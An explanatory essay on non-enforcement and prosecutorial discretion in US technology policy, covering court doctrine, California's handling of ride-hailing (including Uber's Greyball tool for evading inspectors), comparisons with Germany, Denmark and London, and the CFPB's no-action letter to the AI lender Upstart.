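# Non-enforcement and prosecutorial discretion as unofficial technology policy

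## What non-enforcement is and how far US law allows it

Non-enforcement is a decision by officials not to apply a law to conduct that the law covers or may cover. Officials sometimes announce the decision and sometimes just let violations pass. For example, Congress barred app stores from carrying TikTok, the video app, unless its Chinese parent company ByteDance sold it. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and a day later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. In February Attorney General Pamela Bondi told Apple and Google in a letter, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), that the department would not penalise them for carrying the app in that period. She also "irrevocably" gave up any claim the United States might have had against them. TikTok was back in both stores within days,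 although Congress had not changed the law.

Officials have room for non-enforcement because of enforcement discretion, the legal freedom of an agency or prosecutor to choose which violations to pursue. In criminal law this is usually called prosecutorial discretion. Officials set enforcement priorities when they state, publicly or internally, which violations they will pursue first and which they will leave alone. A no-action letter is narrower. In it, an agency or its staff state in writing that they do not intend to act against a described product or practice.

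A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets selected firms operate for a limited time under relaxed rules and supervision. A grace period is a time after a duty takes effect during which officials cannot or will not penalise breaches. Firms can count on a grace period that the legislature wrote into the statute, but one that a regulator merely announces is only a temporary enforcement priority. Sandboxes vary in the same way, since some agencies have the legal power to relax a rule and others can only promise not to enforce it for a time.

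Regulation by enforcement means deciding what a rule means through individual cases and settlements instead of through general rules made in advance. Selective enforcement means pursuing some violators and not others who did the same thing.

### Who can enforce a law

Most laws have more than one enforcer. A federal agency can investigate, fine or sue under the statutes it administers. The Justice Department brings federal criminal cases and represents the government in most civil ones. State attorneys general enforce state law and, where Congress allows it, some federal law. Cities enforce their own ordinances, such as those on taxi licences. Private plaintiffs can sue when a statute or the common law gives them a claim. Under the federal antitrust laws, the Justice Department, a state attorney general and an overcharged customer may all sue over the same price-fixing.

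A federal agency, a state and a customer can each hold a separate claim against a firm, and an official can give up only a claim that is hers to bring. A state or a customer can therefore still sue a firm that has a non-enforcement letter from a federal agency, unless federal law displaces their claims. The TikTok law is unusual. In April 2025 letters from the Department of Justice, Bondi told Apple, Google, Amazon and others that only the Attorney General can enforce it, and that the department would go to court to defend that exclusive authority.

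### From silence to repeal

Officials can decline to enforce a law in ways that commit them to very different degrees, and the table starts with the weakest commitment. The limitation period in the last column is the time an enforcer has to bring a case.

| Method | Who can rely on it | How it ends | Can officials still punish past conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody | An official opens a case | Yes, until the limitation period ends |
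| Published priorities | Nobody, with rare exceptions | Officials issue new priorities | Yes, until the limitation period ends |
| Staff no-action letter | The recipient, on the facts described | Staff withdraw it, or the agency's heads act anyway | Yes in law, rarely in practice |
| Settlement | The parties that signed | A court reopens it, usually after a breach | Other enforcers can; the one that signed cannot, for what it settled |
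| Formal waiver | Whoever the waiver covers | The agency revokes it or lets it lapse | No, for conduct while the waiver was in force |
| Repeal | Everyone | Congress passes a new statute | Often yes, for conduct before the repeal |

The limitation period for most federal crimes and civil fines is five years, longer than a presidential term, so a firm that breaks a rule under a tolerant administration can face a case under the next one. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) adds that each new violation starts a fresh period, so a firm that keeps breaking the rule can still face a case over its latest conduct.

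Agencies can have a reason not to announce a non-enforcement policy. Velikonja (2018) observes in *Accountability for Nonenforcement* that when a policy affects only a few firms, an agency can tell them privately and so avoid court review. Everyone else, including the firms' competitors, may never learn that the policy exists.

Published enforcement priorities reach more people and lead more of them to take legal risks. In *Reliance on Nonenforcement*, the law professor Zachary Price examines what happened after the Justice Department announced that its prosecutors would generally leave alone marijuana businesses that complied with state law. Selling the drug remained a federal crime, and the department stated that its guidance guaranteed nothing. Courts generally reject the argument that a prosecution is unfair because officials had promised restraint. They make a narrow exception when an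 official with apparent authority to interpret the law assured people that the conduct was lawful, but a promise not to prosecute does not qualify. Price offers what he calls "an uneasy defense" of this harsh rule. He argues that if reliance always protected people, officials could cancel a statute by inviting everyone to break it.

The exact wording of a promise therefore matters. In her February letters, Bondi promised no action. In the April letters, she went further and told the companies that they had committed "no violation", which is closer to the assurances that courts have sometimes honoured.

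Staff no-action letters have little legal force. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and other derivatives, says its letters bind only the staff of the division that issued them and apply only to the persons and facts they address, and that third parties may not rely on them. Recipients still treat such letters as fairly safe in practice. Barron and Rakoff cite a 1983 appeals court decision, which noted that a letter from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, did not stop the commission from later suing the recipient, but that the commission had rarely done so.

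A settlement is a contract, so the government cannot simply take back claims it has released. An official who wants a promise to last after she leaves office might therefore invoke the power to settle. Bondi invoked it when she gave up the TikTok claims against Apple and Google, although the government had no case pending against either company.

Unlike an ordinary decision not to enforce, which leaves the conduct unlawful, a formal waiver makes it lawful for as long as the waiver lasts. An agency can grant a waiver only if Congress has given it the power to. For example, the futures commission's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters* (2024), let its staff issue an "exemptive letter", which binds the whole commission, only where the commission has the power to exempt and has delegated that power to them.

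Repeal is the most durable way to protect future conduct from enforcement, but it does surprisingly little for past conduct. Under a general federal statute, penalties that people incurred before a law's repeal still apply unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

### What the courts will review

The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". *The Take Care Clause and Executive Discretion in the Enforcement of Law*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes two readings of this clause that can conflict. Under one, the President has a duty to carry out clear statutory commands. Under the other, the President has control over enforcement, including the choice not to bring a case, which courts have mostly protected.

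The leading decision is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had approved them only for medical purposes. The FDA refused. An appeals court found the refusal unlawful, but the Supreme Court reversed. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies, exempts decisions from judicial review when the law commits them to an agency's discretion. Courts read that exemption narrowly and normally presume that they can review what an agency does, but the Supreme Court held that they should presume the opposite when an agency refuses to enforce the law.

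Justice Rehnquist's opinion gave several reasons for courts generally not to review an agency's refusal to enforce. The agency has to weigh its budget, its chances of winning and its other priorities, which it knows better than a judge does. A refusal usually doesn't coerce anyone, and it gives a court less to review than an enforcement action, whose terms a judge can check against the statute. It also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

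Congress can overcome the presumption by writing guidelines for enforcement into a statute. The Supreme Court's example was a law on union elections under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue after finding probable cause to believe that a violation occurred. A footnote in the opinion leaves open whether courts can review a refusal based solely on the agency's belief that it has no jurisdiction, or a general policy so extreme that it amounts to an abdication of the agency's duties. Barron and Rakoff report that some appeals courts have since suggested they could review a general policy of non-enforcement even though they could not review a single refusal. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to keep such policies private, because a written policy that the public can criticise carries more legal risk than one shared quietly with a few firms.

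*Heckler* settles what a court may review under a statute. A plaintiff must also have standing, meaning an injury of a kind that a federal court can recognise and remedy, and the Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023) made this a second barrier to challenging non-enforcement. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to concentrate on arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered the country unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, relying on two statutes under which the department "shall" arrest certain noncitizens. The trial court found that the policy cost the states money, but eight justices ruled against the states. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for five of the eight held that the states had no standing, because in American law one party has no legally recognisable interest in the prosecution of another.

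Kavanaugh listed situations that might come out differently:

- a defendant claims that officials singled him out for prosecution;
- Congress has specifically authorised certain plaintiffs to sue over weak enforcement;
- the executive has wholly abandoned its duty to enforce;
- a policy confers benefits or legal status as well as forbearance;
- the dispute concerns continued detention of people whom officials have already arrested.

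He also distinguished whether courts can review non-enforcement from whether it is legal. The Court took no position on whether the department was obeying the two statutes, and it denied that the executive has any general power to disregard statutes.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of the eight, agreed only with the result. He thought that the states' costs were a real injury, but that their suit failed because Congress had barred lower courts from ordering the remedy they needed. He also doubted that the majority could limit its reasoning to arrests and prosecutions, since the President's constitutional discretion covers the enforcement of all federal laws. This matters for technology rules, most of which are civil. A state that sued a regulator for ignoring a company's violations could not be sure that *Texas* governed its case, and it would have to overcome the *Heckler* presumption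 in either case.

### Declining a case and suspending a law

Courts seldom rule on whether non-enforcement is legal, so much of the argument has taken place among scholars. Price wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that the executive may have constitutional duties beyond those that any court would enforce. In *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (2014) he tries to define them. He argues that officials may decline to enforce a law in a particular case for reasons specific to it. Unless Congress has authorised it, however, they may not stop enforcing a law against a whole category of offenders as a matter of policy, or license violations in advance.

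Price bases the line on English history. Kings once claimed the power to suspend statutes for everyone and to dispense with them for chosen individuals, and Parliament rejected both powers in 1689. He argues that the US Constitution carries over this rejection. In his account, early federal practice fits this fairly well, because prosecutors dropped many cases on their individual merits but generally did not drop whole categories of cases. He warns that without some such limit, a President would have a kind of second veto that could cancel old laws as well as new ones for as long as the presidency lasted.

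Modern agencies cannot pursue everyone who breaks the law. Price accepts that in fields such as criminal justice, where resources fall far short of the number of offences, officials must adopt general guidelines. He asks them to treat this as setting priorities in service of the statute, not as making policy against it. He concedes that the distinction is more a matter of attitude than a bright line. That seems right, and it is a weakness, because a group that officials rank last may be treated exactly as it would be if they had suspended the law. The test works better in clearer cases, such as an advance promise of non-enforcement to every firm that a statute covers.

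Congress can remove the problem by openly giving agencies the power to waive statutory requirements, and Barron and Rakoff defend this practice. They distinguish "little waiver", a power to handle exceptional cases, from "big waiver", a power to set aside a statute's central provisions. Their main examples of big waiver are in the No Child Left Behind Act on schools and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. They argue that big waiver is useful because Congress is often deadlocked and old statutes become outdated. If Congress can write a detailed scheme and also let an agency depart from it, legislators may agree on rules they would otherwise never pass, and everyone can compare the agency's substitute with the original. Barron and Rakoff admit that legislators could abuse the device by claiming credit for rules they expect the executive to waive.

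Scholars disagree about whether Congress may delegate this power. Kitchen's *Negative Lawmaking Delegations* relies on the Supreme Court's 1998 decision against the presidential line-item veto to argue that the executive cannot cancel the legal force of statutory text, because repeal must go through both houses and the President just as enactment does. Barron and Rakoff think this worry is misplaced, and Deacon sees no special reason to fear agency powers to switch off statutory duties more than ordinary delegations. But none of these writers defends class-wide waivers that no statute authorizes, and Price's two presumptions also weigh against them.

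### What a promise is worth to a firm

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a firm that cares only about money gains from breaking a rule when

*b* > *p* × *F*,

where *b* is the benefit of the violation, *p* the probability of a penalty and *F* its size. Non-enforcement works on *p*. The fine in the statute can stay as large as ever while the expected cost of breaking the law falls close to zero.

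When several enforcers can act and their penalties add up, the right-hand side becomes a sum, *p*₁*F*₁ + *p*₂*F*₂ + …, with one term for each enforcer. A federal promise shrinks the federal term but does not change the state, city and private terms. If the promise is revocable, even the federal term stays above zero, because *p* becomes the chance that the same office or its successors will change course before the limitation period ends. *F* may also grow over time. If a statute sets a fine for each violation, a firm that operates for years under official tolerance comes to face a small chance of a very large penalty.

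Some gains from breaking a rule, such as a large customer base, last after the violation stops, and a fine imposed years later may not undo them. A firm can therefore find it worthwhile to break a rule even when it expects officials to enforce it eventually.

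## Ride-hailing and growth while regulators held back

Ride-hailing companies run phone apps that match a passenger with a nearby driver, set the fare and keep a share of it. Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, a way to book limousines with licensed drivers. Lyft and SideCar launched in 2012 and let ordinary people give rides in their own cars. Within about a year, California went from fining these companies to licensing them.

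### How a violation became a licence in California

Californian cities licensed taxis, which could pick up passengers who hailed them on the street. A state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), licensed "charter-party carriers" such as limousines, which could carry only passengers who had booked ahead. A private car that arrived a few minutes after a passenger requested it on a phone app fit neither set of rules well.

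The companies used the uncertainty from the start. The law review article *Design Thinking* (2017) reports that within three months of UberCab's launch, the CPUC and San Francisco's transport agency ordered it to stop because it was running a taxi company without a licence. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. Its lawyers argued that it only referred passengers to drivers, as a travel website refers people to airlines, and by the end of 2010 the regulators had let it operate without registering.

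*SideCar Cruises On Despite Legal Speed Bumps* (Mission Local, 2012) reports that the CPUC sent cease-and-desist letters to Uber, Lyft and SideCar in August 2012. SideCar replied that calling it a carrier was like calling Airbnb a hotel chain. All three kept operating, and on 13 November the commission fined each of them $20,000. The CPUC (2012) accused them of breaking safety and insurance rules by having no proof of liability or workers' compensation insurance on file, not testing drivers for drugs, and not enrolling drivers in a state programme that alerts employers to trouble on their records. The fine was small for companies backed by venture capital, and nobody forced the cars off the road.

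Five weeks later the CPUC (2012) opened a rulemaking, the formal process for writing general rules, to decide how to treat such services. It had already declared the companies illegal, but it used agreements to let companies operate while it considered changing the rules. On 30 January the CPUC (2013) announced such an agreement with Zimride, Lyft's parent company. The commission's enforcement staff suspended both the cease-and-desist notice and the fine until the rulemaking ended. In return Zimride accepted interim oversight, kept proof of its insurance on file, and checked its drivers against motor vehicle records and a national criminal database.

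A day later the CPUC (2013) announced a similar agreement with Uber, except that some of the safety conditions would apply only if Uber started to use drivers without a charter-party licence. Uber was still mostly a limousine service, so the agency's staff had in effect set the terms on which it could follow Lyft in offering rides in private cars.

Lyft used its agreement at once, opening in Los Angeles on 31 January, according to The Next Web's *Lyft expands to LA after interim agreement with California regulators* (2013). SideCar held out, and SFist (2013) reported that the order against it still stood. PYMNTS later attributed the delay to SideCar's chief executive, Sunil Paul, who wanted the CPUC to concede that SideCar was an information service and that the state needed a subpoena to see its driver and rider data. SideCar eventually signed.

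In April 2013 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, published a policy paper saying that Uber had stayed out of private-car rides because of the legal risk, and that this had given an advantage to rivals whom regulators were leaving alone. Uber would now offer such rides wherever regulators had tacitly approved them by not enforcing the rules against other companies.

The staff's promise did not bind other enforcers. In June 2013 the Los Angeles transport department sent its own cease-and-desist letters to all three companies, although the state had authorised them to operate (Auto Rental News, 2013). The city's resistance faded after Eric Garcetti was elected mayor. He welcomed the CPUC's proposed rules, according to LAist.

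San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, called the agreements "a weakened halfway form of charter-party regulation". The taxi industry's state association complained that the agreements had approved a new regulatory regime before the commission had heard the arguments. The complaint has some merit, because staff had negotiated with the companies one at a time, without the taxi firms that stood to lose most.

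In September the commission adopted general rules. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected nearly every legal argument the companies had made. The commissioners compared Uber to a limousine company's dispatch office and found that using a smartphone to arrange a ride did not change the nature of the ride. Lyft and SideCar had argued that passengers' payments were voluntary, but the commission relied on its 1965 decision in a case about a skating rink owner who wanted to drive customers to his rink. It had held then that even a free ride counts as transport "for compensation" if the business benefits.

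The companies lost the argument over the commission's authority but got most of what they wanted. The commission used a broad statutory power to create a new kind of charter-party carrier, the transportation network company, whose drivers use their own cars. It said it had drawn the rules partly from the agreements with Lyft, SideCar and Uber, which it defended to the taxi association as "a first step toward regulation". Companies already operating could continue if they applied for a permit on time.

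The CPUC (2013) counted 28 rules. The companies had to:

- carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident, more than the state required of limousines;
- run criminal background checks, train drivers and suspend any driver whom a passenger reported as drunk or drugged;
- put every car through a 19-point inspection;
- report each year on where they accepted and refused rides;
- pay the commission a third of one percent of their Californian revenue.

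Ride-hailing companies could not own the cars or pick up people who hailed them on the street. The commission did not limit the number of cars, and it declined to decide whether drivers were employees, because it did not want to dictate business models.

Officials had let the service grow while they learned about it, and one thing they learned was that the insurance rule left some drivers uncovered. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver killed six-year-old Sofia Liu in San Francisco. He had the app on but no passenger, and Uber said its policy did not apply. In 2014 the legislature extended mandatory cover to drivers waiting for a request.

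Uber, Lyft and Sidecar continued to launch services without waiting for approval after they were licensed. When they began offering shared rides with separate fares in 2014, the CPUC told them that this broke state law. It wrote that it "lacks the flexibility to allow a transportation service" that contradicts a statute, although the same limit had not kept it from creating a new regulatory category the year before. None of the three companies said it would suspend the service, according to IDG News Service's *California regulators say Uber, Lyft and Sidecar's car-pool services are illegal*.

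The commission became firmer once it had a licence it could threaten to suspend. The CPUC (2016) imposed a $7.6 million penalty on an Uber subsidiary for failing to report properly and warned that it would suspend the subsidiary's licence if it did not pay. Enforcing the inspection rules took much longer. CPUC's *Resolution TEB-001* (2026) approved a $3.5 million penalty for inspections that Uber had missed between 2019 and 2022. Staff alleged 18,587 violations and Uber admitted to fewer than 1,300. The penalty was under $190 per alleged violation and came more than three years after the last one. Under CPUC's *Draft Resolution TEB-002* (2026), Lyft would pay $1.25 million over the same inspection duty. In May 2026 both companies asked the commission to change the mileage rule they had struggled to follow.

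Other states also used agreements to bring Uber inside the law. In 2015, when Delaware law did not mention ride-hailing, the state's motor vehicle division signed an agreement with Uber that set insurance and background-check terms (Insurance Journal, 2015).

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

The law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) named this way of doing business in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. They apply the term to companies whose business plans require serious effort to change the law. Most companies lobby, but usually to protect a business that is already legal. Carmakers, for instance, fought fuel-efficiency rules, but their business plans did not depend on the government first legalising cars.

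Pollman and Barry describe several tactics. A company starts in a legal grey area and argues that whoever wrote the old rule could not have had its product in mind. It then grows fast, hoping to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. If they do respond, it asks its users to complain. In *Petitioning the CPUC We Want Ridesharing in California*, SideCar's chief executive, Paul (2013), asked customers to press for the new rules a month before the commission voted.

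Uber did this on a larger scale in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit its growth. Barry and Pollman (2016) recount in an earlier draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Users who pressed it saw a 25-minute wait for a car and a link to a petition. The wait was Uber's own prediction, and the company stood to benefit if riders were annoyed. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor backed down.

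Pollman and Barry argue that the strategy works better with money, a product that scales quickly, users who are easy to reach and a service that many people like. They also find that it works better against state and local laws than federal ones, and better in politics than in court. San Francisco in 2012 met all of these conditions. One weakness of their account is that the best-known examples are companies that succeeded, while startups that regulators closed within months rarely become case studies.

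Biber, Light and colleagues look at the same events from the regulator's side in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (2017). They point out that old rules assume a certain kind of business, such as a taxi fleet with an owner and a garage. A new business may exploit an ambiguity in those rules, use an explicit exemption, fall into an unforeseen gap, or solve the problem the rules were meant to fix. A regulator can block it, give it a free pass, apply the old rules or write new ones.

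California first ordered ride-hailing companies to stop, then exempted them from the old rules on certain conditions, and finally wrote new rules. Biber and colleagues warn that exempting newcomers without updating the old rules will probably destroy the old system, because incumbents keep paying for compliance while newcomers do not. They recommend that regulators stay neutral between business models by default and consider separately whether people who relied on the old rules deserve compensation.

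### Austin votes and Texas overrules it

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based background checks, as taxi drivers did. Uber and Lyft said that fingerprinting would put off part-time drivers and that their own checks, which search records by name and other personal details, were good enough. They collected signatures to force a referendum on replacing the ordinance and spent more than $8 million on the campaign, a very large sum for a city vote. On 7 May 2016 about 56 percent of voters chose to keep the council's rules, and both companies stopped service in the city two days later.

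Uber and Lyft then lobbied the state legislature. In May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100, which put a state agency in charge of regulating ride-hailing and barred cities from imposing their own rules. It required background checks for drivers but not fingerprinting. The companies returned to Austin the same day.

Austin enforced its rule, and the companies obeyed by leaving. The state legislature then overrode the city. This fits Pollman and Barry's emphasis on politics, but it complicates the idea that popularity protects these companies, because they prevailed despite losing the popular vote in Austin. By then they had been gone for a year, and smaller services that accepted fingerprinting had taken over the market.

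### Greyball

Uber also had a tool for evading officials who were trying to enforce the law. In March 2017 Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used the tool, called Greyball, since about 2014 to identify people it did not want to serve, including city inspectors who ordered rides to catch drivers.

To identify officials, Uber employees drew a digital boundary around government offices and watched for people who repeatedly opened and closed the app there. They also checked whether a credit card belonged to a police credit union and looked up the cheap phones that city agencies bought for stings. If they decided a user was an official, Uber could show that person a map of cars that did not exist, or cancel the ride. Isaac reported that Uber did this in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, among other places.

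Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permission. The city and Uber then reached a truce much like California's, in which Uber paused while Portland wrote new rules. The city's transport bureau later found that over two weeks in December 2014, Uber had used Greyball against 16 officials and refused 29 of their ride requests.

Uber said that Greyball also protected drivers from violent or fraudulent customers, but within days of the article it promised to stop using the tool against regulators. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. Greyball differs from non-enforcement because officials had decided to act but could not find a car. In the simple model of deterrence, it lowers the probability of a penalty without anyone in government agreeing to it. It also makes official inaction hard to interpret afterwards, because a city with few recorded violations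 may have tolerated Uber, or Greyball may have shown its inspectors ghost cars.

### Places that enforced

Germany stopped UberPop, Uber's private-car service, early. Taxi Deutschland, a cooperative of taxi dispatchers, sued Uber under unfair-competition law in 2014, soon after UberPop launched in German cities. In March 2015 a Frankfurt court banned the service nationwide, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Uber dropped UberPop and continued in Germany with licensed drivers. Uber's users could do little about the ban, because a competitor had brought the case and a judge decided it.

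Danish police and prosecutors brought criminal cases against Uber drivers who had no taxi licence, and courts convicted them. Uber left in April 2017, when a new law required every taxi to have a meter and seat sensors. In 2018 the Danish Supreme Court upheld fines on four drivers, the largest close to half a million kroner (roughly $75,000). An investor can treat a company's fine as a business expense, but a part-time driver facing a bill of that size will probably stop driving. Uber returned in 2025 in partnership with a licensed taxi company.

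London had licensed Uber as a private-hire operator in 2012 and required its drivers to hold licences too, so the dispute there was about the company's conduct. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew the licence, citing the way Uber reported serious crimes and explained Greyball. Hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition supporting Uber. The company could operate while it appealed, and in 2018 a court gave it a 15-month licence after it changed its practices. The authority refused again in 2019 because unapproved drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A court restored the licence in 2020. Uber kept operating throughout, but London used its power to withhold a licence to obtain changes that a city without that power could not easily have obtained.

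The American pattern may therefore depend less on popularity than on who has the power to enforce the law. In California the enforcer answered to politicians, could write new rules itself and could impose only small fines. In Germany a rival could go straight to court. Danish prosecutors had a national statute and could prosecute individual drivers. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and Uber's size when each of them acted also differed. Germany acted within months of the launch, but London waited five years, by which time Uber claimed 3.5 million users there.

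Ride-hailing companies that have grown too big to ban can still be regulated. In New York, the city council capped new licences for ride-hailing cars three years after de Blasio's retreat.

### Who gained and who paid

The best-known estimate of the benefits is in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016). Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would have paid for something and what they did pay. Uber raises fares when cars are scarce, and its software rounds the calculated increase to a fixed step, so two riders in nearly identical conditions could see different prices if one fell just above a rounding threshold and the other just below. The researchers compared how often such riders accepted the fare, across almost 50 million app sessions in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

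"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" found that riders were not very sensitive to price, and that for each dollar they spent on UberX, the cheap private-car service, they got about $1.60 of surplus, or value beyond what they paid. That came to $2.9 billion in the four cities studied in 2015 and, by a rough extrapolation, $6.8 billion across the United States.

The design is clever and the price comparison is convincing. Two of the authors worked for Uber, whose data nobody else could have used. The larger problem is that the figure covers only riders and measures what they would lose if UberX vanished overnight and nothing else changed, so it cannot show what regulators' restraint was worth. If California had kept the companies off the road until its rules were ready, riders would have lost some months of service, and perhaps more if pressure from a popular illegal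 service got the rules written.

The evidence on road deaths is mixed. *The Cost of Convenience*, by Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, compared changes in fatal accidents in American cities where ride-hailing had arrived with changes in cities where it had not yet arrived. Its arrival was associated with a rise of about 3 percent in traffic deaths, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. Congestion and new car registrations also rose, which suggests that the apps put more cars on the road. The paper valued the lost lives at between $5 billion and $13 billion a year, which would cancel much or all of the benefit to riders.

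Anderson and Davis reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021). They argued that the date of Uber's arrival is a poor measure of how much people use it, so they obtained monthly trip data for individual neighbourhoods from the company. They found no consistent effect using arrival dates, but with the trip data they found that ride-hailing had cut total traffic deaths by 4 percent and alcohol-related deaths by 6 percent, mostly at night and on weekends. The trip data measure exposure better, although other researchers cannot easily get them to check the results. A regulator in 2013 had neither study and would not have known whether the service it was allowing raised or lowered traffic deaths.

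Taxi owners' losses are easier to see. Cities had limited taxis by issuing a fixed number of transferable licences, called medallions. A New York medallion cost over $1 million before Uber, and by 2018 some were selling for under $200,000. Uber did not cause all of that fall. A *New York Times* investigation in 2019 found that lenders had inflated the price for years with reckless loans to immigrant drivers, so a crash was likely. San Francisco itself had sold medallions for $250,000 each from 2010, and drivers were still paying off the loans when the state licensed competitors who didn't need medallions.

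Taxi drivers who owned no medallion lost less than medallion owners. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of Disruption?*, compared American cities before and after Uber's entry and found that employed drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, while the number of taxi jobs did not shrink.

### Deregulation, repair or referendum

In their 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article *Spontaneous Deregulation*, Edelman and Geradin describe companies such as Uber as carrying out "spontaneous private deregulation" by ignoring rules that stand in their way until the rules stop mattering in practice. They accept that platforms bring real efficiencies but object to the advantage a company gets from skipping costs that its rivals must bear, such as commercial insurance. The rivals then have to copy it or lose customers. In his 2013 paper, Kalanick comes close to admitting that Uber had faced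 this choice. Edelman went further in 2017 and argued that regulators should shut Uber down because its business model depended on breaking the law.

*A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'*, a reply from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that the phrase "spontaneous deregulation" reflects the incumbents' point of view. It contends that taxi rules had kept competitors out for decades, that ride-hailing companies succeeded because those rules were bad, and that customer ratings police drivers faster than complaints to a taxi commission. On this view, the companies were doing "regulatory bricolage", repairing broken rules that officials had neglected.

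The two sides are partly talking about different rules. The Mercatus argument is strong against medallion limits, which raised prices and protected owners, but weak against the insurance and drug-testing rules behind the CPUC's 2012 citations. Passenger ratings can reflect whether a driver was polite, but not whether an insurer will pay after a crash. The commission seems to have recognized this, because it kept the insurance requirement and made it stricter.

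Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), offers a defence that does not depend on the old rules being bad. Few voters know anything about taxi regulation, and legislators have little reason to revisit it. A company that openly breaks the rules forces the government to decide whether to keep them, after voters have tried the alternative and formed an opinion. Kang compares this to a referendum and stresses that companies can lose it, as some electric scooter firms did when they left their vehicles all over city pavements.

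The cases above raise some doubts about this attractive argument. Austin held an actual referendum, and the state overrode the result. Greyball kept officials from seeing the conduct that the public was supposedly judging. Ride-hailing apps reach mostly riders, and give pedestrians and drivers with medallion loans no way to respond. Money also influences public support. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million to persuade Californians to pass Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as contractors, an issue the CPUC had declined to address in 2013. The measure passed with nearly 59 percent of the vote.

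Kang concedes that the theory applies only where elected governments do the regulating. A competitor with a right to sue has no reason to care how popular the defendant is. American taxi companies did sue, but mostly without success, so the fate of the ride-hailing companies stayed with elected officials whose voters included ride-hailing customers.

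## Fintech and written promises not to act against one company

California let ride-hailing companies operate under signed agreements while it wrote rules for the whole industry. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to police loans, payments and similar products, tried giving a written promise to a single company. In September 2017 it issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, a California fintech (financial technology) company whose software decides who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate.

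Upstart wanted reassurance about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act and Regulation B, the Bureau's rule for applying it, forbid lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulators had long read them as covering "disparate impact", under which a lender can break the law without intending to discriminate. If a neutral-looking test turns down one group more often, the lender must show a legitimate business need for it, and can still lose if a less discriminatory method would meet that need. Upstart's machine learning model considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit scores. Education and jobs differ on average between racial groups, so the company could expect questions about disparate impact.

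### What a firm has to disclose

When it announced the letter, the CFPB said staff would consider products that might significantly benefit consumers and that raised substantial uncertainty about how the law applied. According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB's First No-Action Letter Addresses Alternative Data Underwriting* (2017), the Bureau's 2016 policy reserved letters for exceptional cases. The letters could not cover the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, the Bureau's broadest power.

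An applicant therefore has to tell an enforcement agency that it is not sure its product is legal. Answering ten standard questions in the application for its second letter, Upstart (2020) described a model with more than 800 variables, trained on more than nine million repayment events, that partner banks used to approve and price loans. It conceded that the model might turn down or overcharge protected groups without a good enough business reason, or misjudge borrowers because of errors and biased data. It said it needed a letter because regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests for discrimination but had never specified which results would count as failing for an AI model.

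The Bureau published Upstart's application but kept the compliance plan confidential, so outsiders could read what Upstart thought might go wrong but not the details of how the company would check for it.

### What the Bureau promised and what it left open

In the 2017 letter, the Bureau's associate director for enforcement and supervision wrote that staff had "no present intention to recommend" action against Upstart over how its model complied with the Act (D'Angelo, 2017). The letter was to remain in effect for three years.

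An appendix to the letter limits this assurance considerably. Staff could change or revoke the letter at any time and for any reason. They were not interpreting the law or granting a waiver, and the letter did not bind the Bureau. If the facts Upstart had supplied turned out to be wrong, or it broke its commitments, staff could recommend action over its past conduct. The letter applied only to Upstart, although the company did not make the loans. Cocheo's *CFPB grants first no-action letter* identifies the lender as Cross River Bank in New Jersey.

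The letter did not limit other enforcers' powers. Borrowers can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. State attorneys general can enforce some federal consumer finance law under section 1042 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Bureau. D'Angelo's appendix did not ask any court or agency to defer to the letter.

In return for the letter, Upstart sent the Bureau quarterly data on its applicants, how it decided which loans to approve, and whether the model widened access to credit. The Bureau wanted to learn how unconventional data affected lending.

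### The 27 percent and the 16 percent

In 2019 the Bureau published some of the results Upstart had reported. CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at an average interest rate 16 percent lower. The model approved applicants with fairly weak credit scores, between 620 and 660, about twice as often. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group that Upstart tested.

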